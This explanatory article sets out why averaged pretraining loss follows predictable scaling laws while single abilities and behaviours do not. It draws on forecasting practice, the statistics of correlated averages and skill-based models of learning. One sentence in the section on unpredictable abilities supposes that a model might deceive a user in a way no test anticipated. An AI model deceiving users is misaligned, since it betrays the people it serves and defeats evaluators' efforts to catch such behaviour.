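# Why averaged quantities such as pretraining loss are easier to forecast than single tasks and behaviours

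## What pretraining loss is and how it is forecast

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Later stages train the model for uses such as assisting people or writing code. A big pretraining run can occupy hundreds of processors for months, so developers want to know how good the model will be before they spend the money.

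Developers can often forecast a model's final pretraining loss, which is its average prediction error at the end of pretraining. The loss falls along simple curves as models and training datasets grow, and developers have several times predicted it to within about 1%. They have been much less reliable at predicting what the finished model will be able to do or how it will behave in a given situation. The usual explanation is that the loss averages over vast numbers of tokens and many separate skills, so the peculiarities of each cancel out. How much this explains depends on what the loss measures and what a forecast of it has to get right.

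### What the loss measures

At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss on that token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0 at a probability of 1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

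Pretraining loss is the average loss per token on held-out text, which the developers kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

A loss in nats can be converted back into a typical probability per token. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02. The losses are 0.105 and 3.912, which average 2.01. Undoing the logarithm gives exp(−2.01), or about 0.134, so the model's average loss is the same as if it had given each token a probability of about 13%. The plain average of the two probabilities is much higher, at 46%, because it doesn't penalize the one bad prediction as heavily as the logarithm does. Researchers often quote the inverse of the typical probability, called perplexity. Here it is about 7.5, as if the model were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave equal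 probability to every token in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

The losses of two models can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, split into the same tokens. Computer code, for instance, is easier to predict than prose. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) warns against comparing the losses of two models from the same team because one of them trained on a mix with more code. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that rival developers could share. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but objected that scores vary with the tokenizer and data set, and that the measure leaves out everything after pretraining.

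### The formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of model size, amount of text or computation. The early ones were simple power laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that when the amount of text was the limiting factor, the loss was proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.095. Ten times the text therefore cut the loss by about 20%, since 10^−0.095 is about 0.80. A loss of 2.5 would drop to 2.0, which raises the typical probability per token from 8% to 13%. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 1.6.

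That result is history now, and the main reason is visible in the arithmetic: keep multiplying the text and the predicted loss heads for zero. It can't get there. People can continue most sentences in more than one way, and no model can know which way a given writer chose. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that the curve had to flatten eventually. The form in common use since 2022, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, has a floor:

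loss = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

Here p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens; the developers find e, a, b, i and k by fitting. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of the three terms. The constant e, called the irreducible loss, is the loss of an ideal model and equals the inherent unpredictability of the text. The term a/p^i is the error from having a finite number of parameters, and b/d^k is the error from training on a finite amount of text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss, which falls with scale.

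The loss can also be written in terms of compute, which is what developers pay for. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute grows as p times d. If developers divide each compute budget well between parameters and tokens, the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate, and both fall as compute to the power −ik/(i+k). According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), ik/(i+k) is about 0.154, while nearly all studies that leave out the floor find about 0.05.

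The two exponents differ by about a factor of three, but they describe different quantities. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.154 means that the reducible loss falls by 30%, while an exponent of 0.05 means that the whole loss falls by 11%. Both can be right about the same models if the reducible part is about a third of the total, since 0.05 is about a third of 0.154.

To forecast a large model's loss, developers first settle on a recipe for building models of any size. They train a set of small models, measure each one's loss on the same held-out text, and fit the formula's constants to the results. They then put the large model's planned size into the formula, record the predicted loss, train the model, and compare its actual loss with the prediction.

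### Forecasts of large runs

The best-known early case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law in compute plus a constant to the losses of models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training set. OpenAI reported "high accuracy" and showed GPT-4 on the fitted curve. It published no error figure, and it withheld the model's size, data and compute, so outsiders could not repeat the forecast.

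Forecasts are easier to trust when outsiders can read them before the run ends. Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena, trains language models in public and has made several such forecasts. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models that all follow one recipe. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, and the team predicted its final loss to within 0.2% from runs with 300 times less compute. That error is small compared with the expected drop in loss, which is about a quarter for a 300-fold increase in compute on the old exponent of 0.05.

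In spring 2026 the team tried a less familiar design, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team registered a loss of 2.252 at launch, or a typical probability of 10.5% per token. The finished model did slightly better. Its loss was within 1% of the forecast, according to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, so it lay between about 2.23 and 2.25. Dial reports the same margin for a later model with 67 billion parameters. If only a third of the loss is reducible, a 1% error in the total is a 3% error in the part that scale can change, which is still a good forecast.

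Marin's largest run, with 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, began in August 2026 and finished on 5 November. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of its score on Paloma, a standard set of test texts, again based on runs 300 times smaller. A couple of weeks in, Hall wrote that the run was in line with the team's predictions. But Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model as it trained. Dial lists changes to the data mix and two extensions of the context length (the amount of text the model can take in at once) during the run. Because of these changes, the 535-billion-parameter run is a weaker test of the method than the 129-billion-parameter run.

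Developers create some of this predictability themselves. Dial writes that one goal of the 535-billion run was to show that Marin could train such models "in a stable and predictable manner", and that any large departure from the earlier designs would have meant giving up the evidence that those designs scaled well. OpenAI similarly says it built GPT-4's training methods to behave the same way at every size, because tuning a run that large by trial and error is impractical. Loss forecasts do sometimes miss, and the successful ones don't show that loss will be predictable whatever developers do.

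### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A developer cannot tell from any of these forecasts what the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) calls it paradoxical that loss on a broad body of text is predictable while specific capabilities, inputs and outputs are not. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, so a graph of only those models would have shown a flat line near zero. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher improved similarly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

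Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly, much as daily weather varies more than a seasonal average. This explains how a jump is compatible with smooth overall progress, but not why one task would jump while another improves steadily. Ganguli and colleagues say it is not clear when or why the jumps happen.

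They also list two sources of surprise that have little to do with averages. First, people can give a language model any input, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any topic they liked. Second, even for a given input, the output is hard to predict or control. A developer could forecast every task score perfectly and still miss a behaviour that nobody had thought to test, such as deceiving a user.

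Specific capabilities are still harder to forecast than loss. When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures in 2026, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, as quoted by thezvi, that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity level.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most lawful measurable quantities in a neural network are typically aggregates over many weights and samples, and gives the loss as its first example. It offers this as encouragement to theorists who hope for a mechanics of learning, but cautions that most aggregates obey no simple law, or appear to obey none until they are plotted against the right quantity. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain why the loss is so regular. The paper also cautions that no theory can yet predict the exponents of the scaling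 laws for realistic models and data.

### Three senses of "easy to forecast"

The statement that the loss is easy to forecast combines three claims: that developers can measure it precisely, that it changes smoothly with scale, and that its trend continues beyond the data used to fit it.

Averaging over tokens helps most directly by making the measured loss precise. If one finished model is scored on two large samples of the same kind of text, the two losses will be nearly identical, because each is an average over hundreds of millions of tokens.

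The loss changes smoothly from one model size to the next. Ganguli and colleagues describe only tiny deviations from a simple fit across dozens of models and several orders of magnitude, and OpenAI chose the loss for its GPT-4 forecast because it tends to be less noisy than other measures as compute varies. Precise measurement alone doesn't explain this smoothness. A tester can generate a hundred thousand three-digit sums and measure a model's accuracy to within a fraction of a percent, but the accuracy will still stay near zero for several model sizes and then rise sharply. The explanation has to come from how the skills behind the loss add up.

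A developer about to spend money on a larger model needs to know whether the loss curve will continue, and a good fit to past models is limited evidence that it will. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.25, and two curves agree on the loss there and very nearly on its slope. One is a pure power law with exponent 0.05. The other has a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.154 on the rest. At ten times the compute they give 2.01 and 2.03, a difference few experiments would detect. At a thousand times they give 1.59 and 1.76. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the floor is hard to estimate in advance, and the usual error bars don't cover the risk of choosing the wrong curve. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals, which assume the formula is correct, are too narrow once the forecast leaves the range of compute used in the fit. The forecasts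 that Marin registered in advance are therefore stronger evidence than good fits made after the fact. At 300 times the compute the two hypothetical curves differ by about 7%, and Marin's forecast for its 25-billion-parameter model was off by 0.2%.

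## How averaging cancels independent variation

Averaging makes the measured loss precise because it cancels variation specific to each token. A short formula gives how much precision this adds and shows that the benefit ends when something shifts many of the averaged items together.

### Independent items

One roll of a die can give anything from 1 to 6. The average of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be very close to 3.5, because high and low rolls offset each other. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one source approaches the source's true mean as the number of draws grows.

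To find out how close the average is likely to be, statisticians use the standard error, its typical distance from the true mean. Let s be the standard deviation of the single items (their typical distance from the mean) and s² their variance. Variances of independent items add, so the sum of N items has a variance of Ns². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves s²/N. The standard error is the square root:

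standard error = s/√N

Kalton, Brick and Lê's chapter *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, gives s²/N as the benchmark variance for the mean of N independent draws, where s² is the variance of a single draw. The standard error is the square root of this, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many draws.

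Suppose a developer tests a model on ten million tokens, and the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats. If the losses were independent, the standard error of the average loss would be 3/√10,000,000, or about 0.001 nats, which is 0.04% of an average loss of 2.25 nats. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats, but it adds only about a millionth of a nat to the average.

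Tests of single abilities are much smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a vast pool, so the score is an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole pool. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation s equals √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of right answers. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the model's accuracy on the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 questions, and HumanEval, a common programming test, has 164.

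The 95% range relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of many independent items follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so the range of 40% to 60% is approximate. A model that got every question right on a 20-question test would have a standard error of zero, even though twenty right answers don't prove that it never fails. Many published scores have no error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating them.

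The loss is also less noisy than a graded answer. A model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time scores 1 or 0 on any one attempt, depending on luck. The loss is computed directly from the model's probabilities, so this luck doesn't affect it. Miller calculates that if the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a test's questions, luck in the answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Testers can remove that part by asking each question many times. The other third comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and repetition doesn't reduce it. On a 100-question test of this kind, even unlimited repetition would only reduce the standard error from 5 points to 2.9.

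### Correlated items

A hard question lowers the scores of all repeated answers to it. Statisticians measure this link by the correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that rise and fall in step. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University derive the simplest case, in which the average of two items with the same variance s² has a variance of s²(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if r is 0 and leaves it unchanged if r is 1.

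For N items with the same standard deviation and the same correlation between every pair, the formula becomes:

variance of the mean = s² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r]

The 1/N comes from the N items themselves, and the rest comes from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different items. Averaging divides both contributions by N². The items' contribution therefore vanishes as N grows, but the number of pairs grows as fast as N², so their contribution remains and the variance levels off at r s². The textbook chapter *Random Forests* gives the same formula in rearranged form and concludes that the correlation limits the benefits of averaging.

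A correlation too small to notice between any two items can still account for most of the variance in the average of many items. The table gives an example with s = 1.

| Number of items | Standard deviation of the mean, r = 0 | Standard deviation of the mean, r = 0.01 | Effective number, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 100 |

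With 10,000 items, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of the average about ten times what it would be if the items were independent. The effective number in the last column is the number of equally weighted, independent items whose average would be equally steady. It cannot exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.01 the average of a million items is no steadier than the average of 100 independent ones.

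One way to picture the formula is to split each item's variation into shared variation, which is common to all the items and has variance r s², and idiosyncratic variation, which is specific to that item and has variance (1 − r) s². Averaging N items divides the idiosyncratic variance by N but leaves the shared variance unchanged.

Insurers depend on the difference between independent and shared risks. Suppose an insurer covers $200,000 houses that each have a 1-in-200 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected cost is $1,000 per house. If the fires are independent, the average cost per house has a standard deviation of about $140 across 10,000 houses and about $14 across a million. If droughts instead raise the risk everywhere at once, the fires become correlated. With a correlation of 0.001 between any two houses, the standard deviation is about $470 across 10,000 houses and still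 about $450 across a million, so selling more policies in the same drought zone barely reduces the insurer's risk per house.

Investors have the same problem. Markowitz (1952) argued in *Portfolio Selection* that diversification can't remove all the variance in a portfolio's return, because the returns on securities are "too intercorrelated" for the law of large numbers to apply. He therefore rejected an old rule that told investors to spread their money among the securities with the highest expected return and rely on that law to deliver it. He added that the number of holdings is a poor guide to diversification. Sixty railway securities are less diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

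### Tokens in documents

In a test set, the losses on tokens from different documents are close to independent, but losses within a document are correlated, because a rare language or an obscure subject raises the loss on many of the document's tokens.

Suppose that the ten million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.05. By the formula, the variance of one document's average loss is 9 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 0.459. The documents are independent, so the variance of the overall average is 0.459/10,000. The standard error is therefore about 0.007 nats, seven times the earlier figure, and the effective number of independent tokens is about 196,000.

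The tester can reduce this error toward zero, though, by adding documents. On the same assumptions, the average loss over the 660 million held-out tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a standard error of about 0.0008. Adding tokens from the same documents would reduce the error much less.

Miller measured this effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping multiplied its standard error by 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 710. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. Testers therefore have to estimate the correlation from data,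 because they can't infer it from the number of questions.

### Unequal weights

The formulas so far give every item the same weight. If the weights differ but the items are independent and equally variable, the variance of the average is s² times the sum of the squared weights, where the weights add up to 1. The effective number is therefore:

effective number = 1/(sum of squared weights)

*MDRefine* (2024), which describes software for molecular simulations, gives this formula and attributes it to the statistician Leslie Kish. With equal weights of 1/N, the formula gives N. Kalton and colleagues give the example of a survey that covers 1,000 households in each of two regions, one with 80% of a country's population and the other with 20%. To represent the country, each household in the large region must count four times as much as one in the small region. The 2,000 households are then equivalent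 to about 1,471 equally weighted ones.

In a much more extreme case, one item has half the total weight and a million others share the rest equally. The sum of the squared weights is almost exactly 0.25, so the effective number is 4. Adding another million small items wouldn't change it, because the large item's variation passes into the average at half strength regardless of the other items.

The derivation of the formula in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes that the items' variability is unrelated to their weights. The average varies less than expected from the effective number if the most heavily weighted items vary least, and more if they vary most.

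If every pair of items has the same correlation r, the formula for correlated items also gives the variance of a weighted average, with 1/(sum of squared weights) in place of N. The variance still can't fall below r s², so balancing the weights better can't remove shared variation.

### Precise measurement and extrapolation

All of this concerns the measured loss of an existing model. Developers want to forecast the loss of a future model, and precise measurement gives them limited help.

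Averaging helps because extrapolation magnifies errors. Suppose a developer trains two small models, one with ten times the compute of the other, and plots their losses against the logarithm of compute. The developer then extends a straight line through the two points to a model with 300 times the compute of the larger one. On the logarithmic scale, that extension is about two and a half times as long as the gap between the two small models. If each measured loss has an independent error of 0.007, the forecast has an error of about 0.03, more than 1% of a loss of 2.25. That is as large as the whole margin within which Marin's forecast for its 129-billion-parameter model proved correct. If each error is 0.001, the forecast error is about 0.004. The same calculation with scores from a 100-question test, each with an error of 5 points, gives a forecast error of about 21 points.

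Testing every model on the same text removes much of the remaining error when the goal is to compare them. An unusually hard sample raises all the losses together, so the differences between models stay nearly the same. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason.

However, no amount of test text can show whether the line continues. Averaging cancels errors that differ from item to item, but choosing the wrong curve causes the same error however many tokens the developer scores. Similarly, *Random Forests* explains that the average of many similarly built models has the same bias as any one of them, so averaging can reduce only the variance. Precise measurements of small models would let a developer reject curves that don't fit those models, but not choose reliably between two curves that do, such as the earlier pair with and without a floor. At a thousand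 times the compute, those two differ by 0.17 nats, more than twenty times the 0.007 measurement error, so a test of the finished model would easily show which curve was wrong, but only after the developer had paid for the run.

### Training runs and skills

Developers could also average over training runs. A run's seed, the random number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its data, affects the finished model. If a seed makes a model slightly worse on every test token, it is a source of shared variation, which averaging over tokens doesn't cancel. A test of ten billion tokens would measure that model's loss very precisely, but only further runs with other seeds could show that the seed was unlucky, and developers rarely train their largest model twice.

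Averaging over seeds would also leave some variation. *Random Forests* describes a method that averages many decision trees, all grown from one dataset with some randomness added. The chapter splits the variance of a single tree into a part from the random choices made in growing it and a part from the data that all the trees share. Averaging enough trees removes the first part and leaves the second. In one of its examples, using California housing data, the error stabilizes at about 200 trees. By the same logic, averaging many runs of one recipe would cancel the variation from the seeds, but not the effects of any peculiarity in the training data or the model's design, which all the runs share.

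The usual explanation for why the loss is predictable is that it averages over many skills. A skill is a piece of knowledge or ability that helps to predict some tokens and not others, and the loss reflects all of a model's skills, each weighted by how much it affects the text. Each skill may improve at its own point as models grow, and this variation has little to do with sampling. The separate improvements can add up to a smooth curve if there are many skills, none has too much weight, and they improve at largely unrelated points. If a change in scale or training shifted a large share of the skills together, the loss would shift too.

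The smoothness of the curve depends on the effective number of skills being tested, which in turn depends on how unequal their weights are and how closely their improvements are tied together. The number of test tokens is a poor guide to this. A set of a hundred thousand three-digit sums may contain half a million tokens, but it tests roughly one skill. The average also doesn't show how each skill is doing. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same loss while their losses on individual tokens are spread quite differently.

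## How many abrupt skill gains add up to a smooth loss curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network could learn every skill abruptly and still have a smooth loss curve. Their calculation explains the curve's smoothness well but its steepness less well, because it assumes that how often text requires each skill follows a power law.

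### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. They also assume that networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one and some further down the list. Finally, they assume that the share of tokens requiring the k-th skill on the list falls as a power law:

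p_k = C/k^(a+1)

Here a is a positive number (not the a in the earlier loss formula), and C makes the shares add up to 1. If a is 0.5, then 38% of tokens require the first skill, 1.2% require the tenth and about 0.001% require the thousandth.

In the simplest version, each token requires exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount, g. A network with the first n skills still pays g on every token that requires a later one:

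reducible loss = g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve C/k^(a+1) from n onwards, which is C/(a × n^a). The reducible loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills:

reducible loss ≈ (gC/a) × n^(−a)

With a = 0.5, a network with 100 skills has about 7.6% of the reducible loss of a network with none, and a network with 10,000 skills has about 0.8%.

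Developers choose the number of parameters and the amount of data, so using the formula requires relating these to n, the number of skills learned. Suppose every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to the number of parameters, and the reducible loss falls with exponent a. For data, suppose a network learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples of it. With ten times the text, the network can then learn skills that are ten times as rare. This multiplies n by 10^(1/(a+1)), so the exponent for data is a/(a+1). With a = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for parameters and 0.33 for data.

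### Drops too small to see

Under these assumptions the loss curve is a staircase, with one drop for each skill. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) compared the size of each drop with the reducible loss just before it. Learning the k-th skill removes g × p_k from a reducible loss of about gC/(a × k^a), which is a fraction of about a/k.

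The drops therefore shrink relative to the remaining loss, as the table shows for a = 0.5. (For the first skill the approximation is poor, so that row uses the exact sum.)

| Skill about to be learned | Reducible loss remaining | Share of it that the skill removes | Effective number of skills still to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 38% | 6 |
| 10th | 25% | 5% | 76 |
| 100th | 7.7% | 0.5% | 800 |
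| 1,000th | 2.4% | 0.05% | 8,000 |

If a model had a reducible loss of 0.75 nats, a 0.05% drop would be about 0.0004 nats, which is half the standard error estimated earlier for a test on 660 million tokens. A test of the skill itself could still show an abrupt change.

Nam and colleagues also calculated that, under the same assumptions, training time has to grow by a fraction of about (a+1)/k for the network to reach the next skill. For a = 0.5, that is 15% at the tenth skill and 0.15% at the thousandth. In percentage terms, the drops in loss and the gaps between them shrink at the same rate, so every 1% of extra training time cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, a/(a+1) of a percent. This constant ratio makes the overall curve a power law.

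The last column of the table applies the formula for unequal weights, 1/(sum of squared weights), with each skill weighted by the share of tokens that require it. Counting every skill on the list, the effective number is only about 6 when a = 0.5, even though the list never ends, because the first few skills carry most of the weight. For the skills still unlearned after the first n, it is:

effective number ≈ (2a + 1) × n/a²

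With a = 0.5 this is 8n. A smaller a spreads the weight more evenly and gives a larger number.

The effective number matters because real skills are unlikely to be equally valuable. If the gain g varies independently from skill to skill, with a standard deviation of half its average, the reducible loss is uncertain by about 21% before the network has learned anything (0.5/√5.7, where 5.7 is the effective number of skills). The uncertainty would fall to about 6% by the tenth skill and about 0.6% by the thousandth. Differences between individual skills therefore average out only once the network has learned the common ones. A tiny network's loss can depend on a handful of skills, so a developer who included such networks in a fit would expect some scatter around the curve.

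Having many skills doesn't by itself make the loss curve smooth. If there were infinitely many skills, each used 10% less often than the one before it, every new skill would still remove 10% of the remaining loss, and the effective number of unlearned skills would stay at 19. In the quantization model, each drop shrinks toward zero relative to the remaining loss because skill frequencies follow a power law, whose long tail contains thousands of rare skills that together still account for a meaningful share of the loss.

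### Networks with known skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial problem whose skills they had defined themselves. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label naming one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask used a different set of three positions, and the network had to predict whether the number of ones at those positions was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4.

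The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then fell, earlier for common subtasks and later for rare ones. The average over subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The formula predicted an exponent of 0.29 for the fall in loss with training time, but the measured value was about 0.45. The network learned many of the subtasks faster than the theory predicted.

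Nam and colleagues tried to predict when a network would learn each skill. They replaced the network with a simpler mathematical system in which each skill grows along its own S-shaped curve, independently of the others. They adjusted one constant so that the system matched a real two-layer network learning a single skill, then used it to predict how such a network would learn five. The skills appeared at about the predicted times, but the real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each one. When the researchers varied the network's size, it sometimes used its neurons for a rare skill before a common one, so the order of learning is only roughly fixed.

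In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (September 2026), Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat measured how much averaging smooths abrupt drops in loss. They trained a network on 64 tasks that appeared with different frequencies, each of which required judging whether the sum of two bits was odd or even. The loss on each task fell abruptly, but the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the median task. The network mostly learned more common tasks first, and the rank correlation between a task's frequency and when it was learned was −0.80.

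In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove that abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve in one class of networks. A "student" network learns from random examples to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, whose output is a sum over many neurons, each responding to its own direction in the input. The p-th neuron has a strength proportional to p^(−β), where β is a constant greater than 0.5. The student's neurons can move toward several teacher neurons at once and interfere with each other, so the proof can't assume that the student learns each teacher neuron independently, but Ren and colleagues show that this is nearly true. The student makes almost no progress on a given teacher neuron for a long time and then learns it in a short burst. It learns the p-th one at a time proportional to p^β, and the total error falls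 as a power of training time until the student runs out of neurons.

The proof also shows that the exponent can change even when the skills' weights stay the same. The p-th teacher neuron accounts for a share of the error proportional to p^(−2β), so 2β corresponds to a + 1 in the quantization model. With β = 0.75, the weights are exactly those of a = 0.5. The quantization model then predicts an exponent of 1/3 for training time, while Ren and colleagues get 2/3, because the student learns the weaker neurons sooner than a rule based on frequency alone would suggest. Both loss curves are smooth, but the second is twice as steep on a logarithmic plot.

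Ren and colleagues' result also requires the teacher's neurons to differ greatly in strength. If the strengths differ only by a constant factor, the student learns all the neurons at times too close together to produce a power law. Their setting, with random inputs and a target built from unrelated directions, is far from a language model, but in general many abrupt gains make a smooth curve only when they are spread out in time or scale.

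### Evidence from language models

Language models are harder to test because nobody has a list of their skills. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. They measured the loss on about 10 million test tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from the network's internal form. The average loss of the six smaller models fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model, which didn't fit the trend.

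Michaud and colleagues then looked at the loss on single tokens. On some tokens, it dropped sharply between one model size and the next. They call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene, because a single skill would explain the drop. On most tokens, though, the loss fell at several model sizes. They call these polygenic and suggest that several skills contribute to each prediction.

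The simple derivation assumes that each token depends on one skill, so polygenic tokens, which depend on several, weaken it. In the artificial problem, losses formed two groups because a network had either solved a subtask or not. The Pythia losses did not form two such groups. Most tokens had a loss near zero, and the average came mainly from a minority of hard tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. A token that improves at several model sizes might depend on several abrupt skills or on something that improves gradually. Michaud and colleagues also note that they had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance differences between runs.

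"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for individual skills using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with confidence. For each token, the paper calculated how a small change in every parameter would affect the loss. It then grouped tokens with similar results, on the reasoning that these relied on the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a numbered sequence.

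The quantization model predicts how quickly the sizes of these groups should fall from largest to smallest. An exponent of 0.083 for parameters implies that the frequency of the k-th skill falls as k^(−1.08). The measured sizes fell roughly as k^(−1.24). Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and count the result as compatible with the theory. The test is weak, because the same method gave an exponent of about −1.1 on the artificial problem, where the true value was −1.4.

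The prediction of −1.08 is uncertain too, because the fit to the Pythia losses did not include a floor for irreducible loss. If only a third to a half of those losses were reducible, the exponent for the reducible part would be about 0.17 to 0.25, and the predicted figure would be −1.17 to −1.25. The measured value is not enough to tell which of these predictions is right.

To handle polygenic tokens, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss in two ways in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They first separated it by token, as Michaud and colleagues had done, and then separated each token's loss by direction in weight space, meaning a particular combination of weights that change together. Each short stretch of training moves the weights a little along many directions, and they used calculus to estimate how much the movement along each one changed the loss on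 each token. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for every token and direction. Tokens whose curves bend at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

They tried the method on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers, recording its loss on 5,000 digits of the answers every 20 training steps. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position (hundreds, tens and so on) but didn't identify digits that required carrying a one. About 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when the loss was split by direction. The average loss had flattened by step 1,000. After that point, none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had a breakthrough, but 35.5% of the groups based on the split loss did.

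A second model, with 40 million parameters, was trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the loss rose on average. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model learned to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups improved suddenly along a direction while their total loss fell smoothly.

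They also found pairs of groups that moved in opposite directions. When weight changes improved predictions for noun phrases that rename another noun, they worsened predictions for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, and vice versa. The improvements were generally larger than the declines. Some of the smoothness of the total loss may therefore come from changes that offset each other, which is a different mechanism from skills arriving at different times.

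The 35.5% figure is less direct evidence of abruptness than it seems. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, even a gentle one. The percentage therefore measures how many groups change late in training, and only the plotted curves show how suddenly they change. For each direction, the researchers also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, about half of the tokens in both experiments. Both models are small, and the breakthroughs occur during a single training run. A developer's forecast compares finished models of different sizes, and a skill that appears suddenly during one run might still arrive gradually across sizes.

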